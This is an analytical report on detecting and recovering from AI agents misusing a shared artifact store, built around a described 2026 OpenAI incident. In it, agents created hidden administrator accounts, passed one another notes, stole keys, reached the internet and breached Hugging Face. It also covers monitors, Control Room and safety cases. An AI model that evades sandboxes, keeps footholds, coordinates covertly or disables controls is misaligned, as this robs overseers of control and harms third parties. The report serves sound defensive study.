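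Reviewing one action at a time isn't enough to detect misuse of a build system, because fetching a package, saving a file and changing a setting may each be routine. Monitoring the whole sequence of actions in a run suits build systems well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes adding such monitoring after the company paused internal access to a long-running model that had behaved in ways earlier tests had not captured.

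To find persistence, reviewers also have to follow files from one run to another. They can use the store's access log to identify when a run reads something an earlier run left, and they should then see both transcripts. A request for help may look harmless in the first transcript but much more serious once another agent has answered it.

### Three alerts in July's story

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Better sensors can help a company notice more warning signs, but they don't help if people see a warning and set it aside.

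On June 27, the monitoring tool worked and responders recognised the message board, but they let the run continue. This was mainly a failure to escalate. Detection probably also failed in part, since agents had taken administrator control the day before and responders did not find the agents' account until July 5.

The July 5 alert came after the agents' traffic had brought the store down. The monitoring deserves little credit for this, because a quieter intruder would not have caused an outage. People acted quickly once they found the account, but the late discovery led to an incomplete escalation, and the leaders in charge still didn't know about the message board when the tests restarted two days later.

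OpenAI's timeline lists no further alert until July 19, although the attack on Hugging Face took place in between. Missing it was the most serious detection failure, because OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which announced the breach on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until July 20.

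On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the store's permissions at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. By then, according to the timeline, agents had read the stored secrets at 14:43, taken control of the underlying machine at 15:59 and created another administrator account at 16:48. The agents already had some access when the alert came, so an immediate stop would not have prevented all the damage. But OpenAI noticed the problem before much of the worst damage and responded too slowly to prevent it.

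### A thousand false alarms a day

The advice on June 27 looks plainly wrong in hindsight, but the people who answer alerts have to judge them without it, and most of the alerts they see are false. An invented example shows why.

Suppose a company runs a million jobs a day and ten of them are harmful. Its monitor flags 90% of the harmful jobs and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it produces

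*true alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9*

*false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000*

Only nine of about 1,009 alerts are real, or one in 112. The monitor correctly clears about 99.9% of harmless jobs, but there are so many of these jobs that the other 0.1% produce about 1,000 false alarms. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, the company needs about 252 hours of work a day, or 32 people working eight hours each. A person who has just dismissed a hundred false alarms will expect the next one to be false too.

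Tests on real transcripts suggest that a false-positive rate of 0.1% may be optimistic. Hall and Thompson asked several AI models to find misbehaviour in agent transcripts that METR's reviewers had labelled. When allowed to flag 5% of harmless transcripts, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. All the models recognised one case close to the concern here, in which an agent altered scoring code in a package library that it shared with the grader.

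A 5% false-alarm rate is manageable for a few thousand transcripts, but it would produce 50,000 false alerts a day at the company in the example. A second, more careful check can greatly reduce that number. The last row below assumes that this check keeps 95% of the true alerts and dismisses 98% of the false ones.

| Monitor | Harmful jobs flagged, out of 10 | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
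|---|---|---|---|
| 80% detection, 5% false alarms | 8 | 50,000 | 0.016% |
| 90% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| The same, with a second check | 8.6 on average | 20 | 30% |

One person could review the roughly 29 remaining alerts in about seven hours. However, the second check also dismisses a few true alerts, which lowers overall detection from 90% to 85.5%. The company should test the second check on alerts that the first monitor actually raised, because the harmless jobs among them already look suspicious and may be much harder to dismiss than ordinary jobs.

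Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but do not look practical where a company must catch nearly every case. Their transcripts came mostly from test tasks, so the auditors could do better or worse on build jobs. False alarms will be a problem at any company where harmful jobs are rare.

### Sorting alerts and deciding who acts

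Some alerts don't require a judgement about whether behaviour is suspicious, such as an alert for any new entry from a read-only test run. OpenAI plans to use tripwires, which could include a fake credential that no legitimate job has reason to use. Rules like these cover only particular actions, but they produce few false alarms, and a company can write many of them for an artifact store because most normal uses of the store are predictable.

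Grouping alerts also saves time, because one person can deal with all 300 alerts from a broken task that runs 300 times. Groups should also extend over weeks. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed the message board in May. If that team had opened a case, the June 27 responders would have had the second report about the same store. A sensible rule would send the second report to somebody more senior, whatever the first responder had decided.

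A company should write down who decides what before an alert arrives. For a build system, the rules might begin like this:

| What the alert shows | Who decides | What happens if nobody can explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A run keeps requesting a package it cannot have | The team that owns the task | The team checks the task that day |
| A run reads something that another run left | Security and alignment staff on call | They pause both runs |
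| An account, key or setting changes without an approved request | A senior incident leader | The leader pauses every run that can reach the store |
| Logs stop arriving from a machine | Security staff on call | They pause the runs on that machine |

OpenAI was developing a protocol of this kind in August. It will define how serious different behaviours are, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs. It will also state which teams must take part and who may pause work, notify outsiders or approve a restart. OpenAI says agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. For example, a security engineer might see a message board as only some odd files, while an alignment researcher would want to know why separate runs were cooperating.

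### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI aims to notify people within 30 minutes after its monitors identify concerning activity. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on software that would stop an evaluation if nobody answered.

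The June 27 run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under the new rule, a run with an equally serious alert would stop unless somebody showed that the alert was false. If OpenAI had applied both half-hour limits to the July 19 alert, it would have paused the runs by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the secrets. That alert came from a security tool, not the reasoning monitors, so the same limits should apply to alerts from either source.

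A company could pause many more jobs than those that trigger its most serious alerts. In the invented example, pausing every flagged job would interrupt about 1,000 harmless jobs a day, or 0.1% of the total, which may be cheaper than paying 32 people to check them immediately. This works for short jobs that can easily resume. Pausing a large training run by mistake could leave thousands of chips idle, so a person should usually make that decision.

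An agent can also do a lot in an hour. In June, agents used their new administrator access to create two accounts in less than half an hour. The limits on what a run can write and reach therefore have to hold while people investigate.

In a later case, which appears to be the September 20 escape, OpenAI's monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run did not stop for another two and a half hours, according to an OpenAI report that Rein cites. The delay came while people decided what to do and carried it out.

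### What the monitoring costs and covers

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches, but the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not say how much of its total computing it monitors, so the overall increase is unclear. If monitoring covered half of all model activity, it would add about 10% to the total.

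Before the incident, OpenAI did not apply this monitoring to every training run or other use of a model with tools. Its August accounts differ somewhat on what it had prioritized. One mentions both internal use and reinforcement learning on the most advanced models, while the other says the company had focused on internal coding rather than research. By August 18, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for any use of Astra with tools.

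OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this claim when it already knew what the agents had done. Its technical report gives no false-alarm rate, so a reader cannot tell how many other alerts the team would have had to handle at the same time.

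The claim is still plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. It is much less certain that an earlier page would have prevented the breach, because the June 27 alert came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and the people who investigated it let the run continue.

### What a fair test measures

A test of monitoring should report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at the same setting, because any monitor can catch more by flagging more. It should also report coverage, meaning the share of all relevant activity that the monitor sees. If harmful jobs are equally common in the monitored and unmonitored parts, then

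*share of harmful jobs caught = coverage × detection rate*

A monitor that covers 80% of jobs and detects 90% of the harmful ones it sees would catch 72% of all harmful jobs. Response time should run from the harmful action until somebody stops it. The slowest responses deserve as much attention as the average, since an intruder may need only one slow response.

A small test can give too much confidence in a monitor. If a company plants 20 test cases and its monitor catches them all, the true detection rate could still be 86%, because a monitor with that rate would catch all 20 about 5% of the time. Checking a random sample of unflagged jobs won't reveal much either. In the invented example, one harmful job remains among about 999,000 unflagged ones, and a sample of 1,000 would have about a 0.1% chance of including it.

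Planted cases are therefore necessary, and some should test the people as well as the software. An authorised engineer could create an unexplained account in a copy of the store without warning the on-call staff, then record who responds and how long they take. Running a monitor over old transcripts cannot measure how staff respond. OpenAI now uses recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current activity and red-teaming, in which authorised testers try to defeat a defence. The mixture makes sense because a monitor that engineers improved after an incident should do well on that incident.

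Outside evaluators can make these results more credible. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that evaluators work inside the company and test specific claims about its monitoring, including that monitors cover every internal use of its models, that they would detect a rogue internal deployment, and that the company has good reason to trust them. The last claim is difficult to establish because companies often build monitors from their own models. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model can fairly audit another model from the same company.

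*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes weaknesses found during a three-week exercise. The findings apply to OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on and before July 21, and the exercise did not assess changes then under way. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. If written reasoning becomes less informative, defenders will have to depend more on the store, identity and network logs, which record what a run did whether or not the model explained it.

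## Removing a foothold and restoring trusted systems

When logs show that a model has left an account or key in an artifact store, the company has to remove that access, find out what else changed, and decide when the store is safe to use again. OpenAI did this twice in July 2026. The first time, it had a clean store running within hours, but agents were misusing it again within two days. The second time, it shut down far more and removed the store from its research environment.

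### How long the agents kept their access

Each day of undiscovered access adds to the cleanup, because every build that used the store in the meantime becomes suspect. The timeline that OpenAI published gives these delays, with all times in UTC:

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain administrator access, June 26, 20:15 | Responders open a security incident, July 5, 19:50 | 8 days, 23 hours, 35 minutes |
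| Agents steal the signing key, July 13, 08:46 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, July 19, 12:03 | 6 days, 3 hours, 17 minutes |
| The July 19 alert, 12:03 | Responders begin stopping the runs, 17:37 | 5 hours, 34 minutes |
| Responders begin stopping the runs, 17:37 | Responders delete an administrator account made that day, July 20, 00:55 | 7 hours, 18 minutes |

Together, the first two delays mean agents had undiscovered administrator access for about 15 of the 23 days before the July 19 alert. New activity involving the store's permissions triggered that alert, and investigators learned of the stolen key only afterwards. If agents had not used the key, its theft could have gone unnoticed for much longer than six days.

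### The order of the response

A response works best in roughly this order:

| Step | What goes wrong if responders skip it or do it too late |
|---|---|
| 1. Stop the runs | Agents keep changing the store and may put back what responders delete |
| 2. Preserve evidence | Nobody can work out how the agents got in or what else they changed |
| 3. Revoke credentials and signing keys | A later model gets in with access that still works |
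| 4. Isolate the store | Builds keep fetching altered files, and secrets can still leave |
| 5. Rebuild from sources held elsewhere | Hidden changes survive on the old server or in its backups |
| 6. Check every artifact made during the exposure | Altered programs keep running after the store is clean |
| 7. Reopen by stages | A flaw that responders missed affects every run at once |

Responders don't have to finish each step before starting the next. Once the runs have stopped, one person can copy the store's disks while another cuts its internet connection. To stop a run, responders should freeze it, disconnect it and copy its files and memory rather than delete it, because a sandbox's files usually disappear with its container.

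Preserved files connected OpenAI's agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had kept material in an account on an outside hosting service. Responders saved this material before removing it, found Hugging Face credentials in it and contacted Hugging Face on July 20. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and had found the address of OpenAI's package store while investigating. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) says OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible.

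Responders can also lose evidence if they investigate for too long before stopping the runs. At 17:11 on July 19, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs, programs and storage that agents had created in OpenAI's cluster were deleted. OpenAI does not say who or what deleted them.

Responders should cancel the old signing key immediately but create its replacement only on a rebuilt server, because an intruder who still controls the old server can copy the new key. They should also delete unauthorised accounts as well as replacing the key. Anyone with the old key can make new administrator credentials, as a later model did at OpenAI, and any account with its own password remains after the key is replaced.

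Responders may have to replace many secrets. The 956 secrets that agents read on July 19 included the package store's own master keys. If it took ten minutes to replace each secret and test whatever depends on it, the whole list would take about 159 hours, or a week's work for four people. A company should decide in advance which secrets give the most access, so that responders can start with those.

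The rebuilt store must not inherit anything from the compromised one. A backup made on July 1, for example, would have restored both administrator accounts that agents created on June 26. It is safer to start with an empty store, download public packages again and build internal ones from the source repository, checking them against digests kept elsewhere. The machines used for rebuilding have to be clean too. OpenAI's agents had stolen tokens for its CI platform, so rebuilding anything there was risky until OpenAI had replaced the tokens and checked the platform. For the same reason, the model under investigation should not write the recovery scripts.

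### The responses of July 5 and July 20

OpenAI's two responses differed most in how much they covered:

| | Starting July 5 | Starting July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7 | Blocked ExploitGym entirely |
| Credentials | Revoked the agents' credentials and removed the shared login from new runs | Removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created |
| Package store | Rebuilt it and had it online in under five and a half hours | Disabled 311 repositories (sections of the store) used for messages, then removed the store from the environment |
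| Surrounding systems | Reported no wider rebuild | Reinstalled compromised machines and began rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage |
| Models | Reported no action | Locked down the model family's weights and stopped training the main model and its derivatives |
| Reopening | Restarted tests the day after the rebuild | Reviewed each workload separately, with many still paused on August 18 |

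The July 5 response dealt with the footholds that responders had found. Nothing in the public record shows agents using the June accounts again. The agents tried to become administrators on July 9 but did not succeed until July 13, when they used a new flaw, a little over a week after the rebuilt store came online.

Other kinds of misuse returned much sooner. Agents reached the internet 46 hours and 50 minutes after the rebuilt store came online, and left their first new message after 62 hours and 45 minutes. Responders had blocked one route to administrator access, but the store was still shared, writable and connected to the internet.

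Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues from a security engineer's point of view that the case was a major operational failure rather than a demonstration of AI ability. OpenAI had isolated its agents from one another but given them all access to one component with a network connection. This account explains well why the July 5 rebuild failed, but it is less useful for handling the models, because ordinary incident response has no standard procedure for an intruder that may have learned from the break-in.

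OpenAI had preserved the old store's disks, so examining them more closely before restarting the tests might have shown how agents used their notes to get online. But the people in charge did not know there was a message board to look for. Spending a day or two reading the preserved files would have been a short delay compared with the weeks of disruption that followed.

The July 20 response was much more thorough, but it was also incomplete. OpenAI's teams reported by July 23 that they had shut down all work involving the model family, but on July 29 OpenAI found and shut down another checkpoint from that family, which had been handling little traffic. OpenAI also does not say in its technical report whether the July 5 response included a second copy of the package store, where agents were exchanging messages by June 17, according to the company's timeline. Responders need a complete list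 of running models and stores to be sure they have stopped them all.

### Control Room

OpenAI has since built such a list for its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. The system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it.

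A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's ID. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if Control Room has marked it as stopped. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because recent permissions are cached. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay until jobs stop immediately.

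The 35 seconds start only after a person or an automatic rule decides to act. Under OpenAI's August targets, up to an hour could pass before that decision, and Control Room would add about 1% to that hour. On July 19, Control Room could have shortened the work of stopping the runs, but not the investigation that came first.

During the September 20 escape, the run should have stopped automatically but did not, so staff had to end it by hand, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026).

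If Control Room breaks down, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, it refuses all requests for model output until it is working again, 凤凰网 reports. Engineers call this failing closed. If it failed open instead, jobs would continue without it, and an agent could escape control by crashing it. This is a realistic concern because OpenAI's agents had already crashed the package store accidentally.

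A fault in Control Room can halt research on all of OpenAI's most advanced models, so engineers under pressure may want a way around it. Any such bypass should require two people and leave a permanent record. A subtler danger is a change that removes one job from Control Room's list of stopped jobs while the system still appears to work. A company can test for this by regularly stopping harmless jobs and checking that they stay stopped.

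Halting a model's output does not undo what the model has already done. A program it started may keep running, and the model's accounts, keys and altered files remain in place. A rogue internal deployment might escape the halt if it ran on software that did not check for Control Room's permission. Control Room therefore makes the first step of a response fast, but the other six still take people much longer.

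### Checking what the store delivered

Other machines may still be running files they fetched before the store was rebuilt. To find these files, responders have to decide when the exposure began. At OpenAI, the period ending July 20 is 24 days if it starts with the first administrator access on June 26, or 91 days if it starts with the first file an agent left. The shorter period is reasonable if ordinary users could not replace trusted packages, but responders who aren't sure of that should use the longer one.

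They can then list every file from that period whose digest does not match one recorded elsewhere. Next they add every artifact whose provenance names one of those files as an input, then everything built from those artifacts, and repeat until the list stops growing. If one suspect package went into 20 programs, and each of those helped build 15 others, the list would have 1 + 20 + 300 = 321 entries. Test results also belong on the list if a suspect program produced them.

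Responders can clear an artifact of suspicion by rebuilding it elsewhere and getting the same digest, provided that its source and inputs are clean. They should not rely on a lack of suspicious entries in the store's own log, since the intruder might have changed the log. They should replace anything they cannot check, starting with the software that monitors models.

OpenAI looked for any use of the substituted container image, but its technical report does not describe a check of everything the artifact store delivered during the exposure. OpenAI may have run such a check without publishing it, but outsiders can't assume that it did.

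### When a store can be trusted again

A company can never prove that it has found every foothold. It can set conditions for reopening that would expose the most likely mistakes:

- Responders can explain how the intruder gained each kind of access, and have changed the design that allowed it as well as fixing the particular flaw.
- Old passwords, tokens and signing keys no longer work, and somebody has tried them.
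- Every file in the rebuilt store matches a digest recorded outside it.
- Models at least as capable as the intruder have attacked the store, and engineers have fixed the flaws they found.
- Somebody who is not responsible for the delayed research has approved the reopening.

OpenAI's rebuilt store of July 6 would have failed the first condition. The company later came closer to meeting the fourth when it had its strongest models attack the new training environment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, also called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

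Reopening should start with the least dangerous work. In July, OpenAI let cybersecurity tests, some of the riskiest work it had, use the rebuilt store after about a day. A company that still needs a shared package store could reopen it like this instead:

| Stage | Who may use the store | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers only | The old credentials fail and all digests match |
| 2 | Less capable models, with read-only access | 3,000 runs without an unexplained entry |
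| 3 | The most capable models, on ordinary tasks | 30,000 runs without an unexplained entry |
| 4 | Cybersecurity tests | Only if the tests cannot run without the store |

The numbers come from a simple calculation. If a fraction *p* of runs would misuse the store, and runs behave independently, the chance of seeing no misuse in *n* runs is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If each run has probability *p* of misusing the store, the chance of seeing no misuse in *n* runs falls to about 5% when *n* is 3 divided by *p*. So 3,000 clean runs are fairly good evidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 would misuse the store, and 30,000 are similar evidence for one in 10,000. The evidence is weaker if the monitor misses some misuse, or if the runs are too similar to count as independent. It also applies only to the kind of work in the sample. A week of routine package installation without misuse would be little evidence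 of how agents behave when stuck on impossible cybersecurity tasks.

### Models trained or tested during the compromise

If a model could reach the artifact store during a test, the company should throw out the score and repeat the test in a clean environment. The model may have found another run's answer, which would make it look more capable than it is. The test may also have been tampered with in a way that hid dangerous behaviour. The company should also review any decision to release or widely use a model if the decision relied on those scores.

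Models that trained with access to the store are harder to restore, because the company may have no clean checkpoint to return to. According to the timeline Willison put together from a talk by OpenAI, the company began one training run on May 7, five days before an agent left the first deliberate note in the store, so a checkpoint from those five days could not have learned from the message board. But on June 11, when the board was already a month old, OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" model with access to the store. The only version of that model certain to predate its exposure would be the one the run started from, and even that might have picked up habits in earlier training.

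OpenAI chose not to continue with the main model from the July incident. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of that model and its derivatives. It moved the affected model family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys that protected them. Stan reports that OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model that got online on September 20.

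Retiring a model is the safest choice, but it was relatively easy in July because OpenAI had never planned to release that one. A company that found the same exposure in its next major product would have a strong financial reason to decide the model was fine, so it should set a rule for handling exposed models before it knows which model is affected. A sensible default would be to return to a clean checkpoint if one exists, and otherwise to use the model only for isolated research.

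OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* distinguishes sandboxed research, internal use and public release. An exposed model could remain at the research stage, where it cannot write code or training data for other models. Good results on alignment tests would be some reason to move it beyond that stage, but a weak one if the concern is that it learned to hide misalignment.

Keeping a locked copy of the model is better than deleting it immediately, because researchers can use the copy to find out what the model learned. But the company must then protect the weights of a model known to be good at breaking into systems, so it should limit who can load the copy and set a date for deciding whether to keep it. Code and data that the model produced after its exposure should go on the same list as the suspect packages, even if the model never runs again.

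## Judging whether the protection is enough

A company that keeps using its models has in effect decided that its protection is good enough. A safety case puts the reasons in writing so that other people can check them for mistakes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument about deploying a system in one particular context.

A coding agent might be acceptably safe in a sandbox with no package store, but not in one where it can publish container images. A safety case for this risk therefore has to state which models it covers, which systems they can reach, and when someone last checked.

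### Four claims and their evidence

The main claim might be that a misaligned model working in these systems cannot leave behind anything that causes serious harm before the company finds and removes it. To support this, the company needs narrower claims about access, artifact integrity, detection and recovery:

| Claim | Evidence for it | A finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Access: no test or training run can write where another run or a production build will read | A list of permissions exported from the live systems, and the results of attempts to break the separation | An entry in a store from a run that should have had read-only access |
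| Artifact integrity: every program that trains, serves or monitors models came from reviewed source through an approved builder | The share of running programs that pass digest and provenance checks, and the results of independent rebuilds | A running program that matches no recorded build |
| Detection: staff would notice a violation in time to stop it | Coverage, detection rate and false-alarm rate, and the slowest response to a planted case | A violation that the company learns about from an outsider |
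| Recovery: the company can remove what a model left and everything built from it | A timed exercise, and a list of everything that used the model's outputs | An old credential that still works after the exercise |

OpenAI's package store in early July would have failed on access, because runs could write to places that other runs read from. It would have failed on detection, because OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face's announcement, and on recovery, because agents were misusing the rebuilt store within two days. Artifact integrity is harder to judge, because OpenAI's technical report does not describe a check of everything the store delivered.

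Records of what a system did are better evidence than descriptions of what it should do. After July 5, new runs no longer had the shared login, and OpenAI could truthfully have written that in a policy. But agents still left one another messages, using requests that needed no login.

As with a second builder, extra safeguards add little if the same cause can defeat them all. Suppose, using invented numbers, that access limits, integrity checks and detection each fail against 10% of attempts. If they fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. Now suppose that in 2% of cases a single cause defeats all three, such as an administrator account that controls the store, the build rules and the logs. Then

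*P(all three fail) = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021*

or about one attempt in 48. The common cause is now responsible for nearly all the risk, so improving any one safeguard would hardly help. A company should list the accounts, people and models that its safeguards have in common, and reviewers should read that list first.

### OpenAI's guidelines and its reviews

OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases on September 28, while training of its most capable models was still paused. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model that comes out of a run is not the one reviewers assessed at the start.

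*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account by 卜, reports that the documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI wants several layers of protection around the sandboxes and the research infrastructure that hosts them. It also wants tamper-proof records of agents' actions in training, evaluation and internal use. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) adds that the company should be able to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model so that it can remove the effects.

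These measures fit the claims about access, detection and recovery fairly well, but artifact integrity gets less attention. 卜's account mentions no requirement to check who built the packages and images that a training run uses, and a company following the guidelines should add one.

OpenAI also wants someone from another team to look for holes in the safety case, estimate the risk separately, and write a dissent report that the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case. Any one of them can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI intends to start pausing all affected runs immediately.

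Individual vetoes are a good idea because a reviewer with doubts doesn't have to persuade the others. But everyone with a veto works for the company whose research it would delay. OpenAI tries to counter this by including safety cases in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for each run. It also plans to show the cases to internal overseers, such as its Safety and Security Committee, and to give auditors enough access to check them. The company was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

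In its November account, OpenAI says a model is reviewed before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in sandboxes. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Once staff can use the model, OpenAI depends more on alignment tests and close monitoring.

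For build systems, the move to staff use matters more than the public release because it gives the model real work in the company's repositories, where its code can end up in the tools that train and monitor later models. The review at that stage should therefore examine all four claims for coding agents, whose jobs require them to write. But the agents that took over OpenAI's package store in July were still at the research stage, so test environments need a safety case before this review. The September guidelines would meet that need if OpenAI applied them to evaluations as well as training runs.

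### METR's October review of Anthropic

Anthropic has published a long argument of this kind, and METR has reviewed it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the company's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

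Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) fits this assessment. It divides its argument into eight claims, the first of which is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The sixth deals with misalignment that is present throughout a model's behaviour without the company knowing, and concludes only that catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". So if the first claim is wrong, the safeguards provide limited reassurance even by Anthropic's own account.

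METR's agreement should give little reassurance to someone who has to protect a package store. The overall risk can be low even if the store is badly protected, so long as current models lack the skill to use it unnoticed. A more capable model could make the same store dangerous.

The review was also relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It redacted nothing. After feedback from Anthropic, the reviewers made minor changes to the wording and method but kept all their conclusions.

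Anthropic had acknowledged some of the same weaknesses in August. Its list of limitations includes the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, that these capabilities change suddenly with scale, and that models recognise tests more often than it thinks. So the disagreement seems to be mostly over how much these weaknesses matter. The report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch mistakes but shouldn't count as an outside opinion.

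METR had much better access for a later study but could publish less of what it learned. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is legitimate, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

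METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The threshold concerns automated research, not hidden sabotage, so this does not refute the claim about covert capabilities. It does suggest that a company may be slow to recognise that a limit on its models' capabilities no longer holds. METR (2026) had earlier agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's February section on automated research but found its evidence inadequate.

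Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to discuss verifying safety cases, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or disprove. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity and not for METR, would rather have companies and outside investigators publish far more concrete evidence, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions and judge how good the evaluators are.

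Build systems may be one of the easier places to judge whether protection is enough, because they raise questions with definite answers, such as whether a revoked key still works, whether one run can read another's files, and whether a running image matches its recorded digest. A company could often publish those answers without revealing much about how its systems work.

### What the law requires

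California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in 2025, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI both cover parts of this problem. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Their main duties on internal use, security and incident reports are these:

| Subject | California's Act | EU Code | Does it reach build systems? |
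|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models, including models that get around oversight, and send the state regular summaries of their assessments | Developers must assess serious risks during development as well as after release | Yes, if tampering could contribute to a catastrophe |
| Security | Large developers must explain how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders | Developers must protect models against outsiders and insiders | Mostly indirectly, where a build machine or store can reach the weights |
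| Incident reports | Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developers have five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights | Only if the incident is serious enough |

Delaney and colleagues pointed out that the Code counts sabotage by models as an insider threat. The Code is therefore somewhat more directly relevant to a package store than a rule that only protects weights.

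OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company interprets its duties. It defines severe harm to include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally, when the risk comes from getting around oversight. This leaves unclear whether it would cover an unreleased model in a test run, which was the situation in July.

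OpenAI names model weights, training data and customer data as the critical assets in its framework. Under this list, a build system matters mainly as a way to reach one of them. But an altered package could disable a program that monitors models without touching any of these assets, so a company that protects only them could leave a serious gap. OpenAI (2026) published the framework on May 28, two days after agents used notes on their first message board to help them reach the internet.

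It can also be hard to tell whether an incident must be reported. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that secretly kept an administrator account in a package store might qualify, but one that left a note asking for a file probably would not. The agents in July are a harder case, because they took control of important systems but seldom tried to hide from people.

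California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a vague framework creates a weak duty. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended this as necessary for flexibility. Companies do need room to change their methods, but they could still promise a result, such as that no test run will be able to write to a production store.

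OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require AI developers to secure the systems they control, citing the compromise of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Such a rule would be more useful if it named build systems and artifact stores, because companies would then be less likely to treat them as ordinary office software.

### Capability, alignment or security?

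Companies use several kinds of safeguard, and people disagree about which to rely on most. METR thought that Anthropic's protection in July came mostly from its models' limited capability. Others would rely more on alignment training or infrastructure security.

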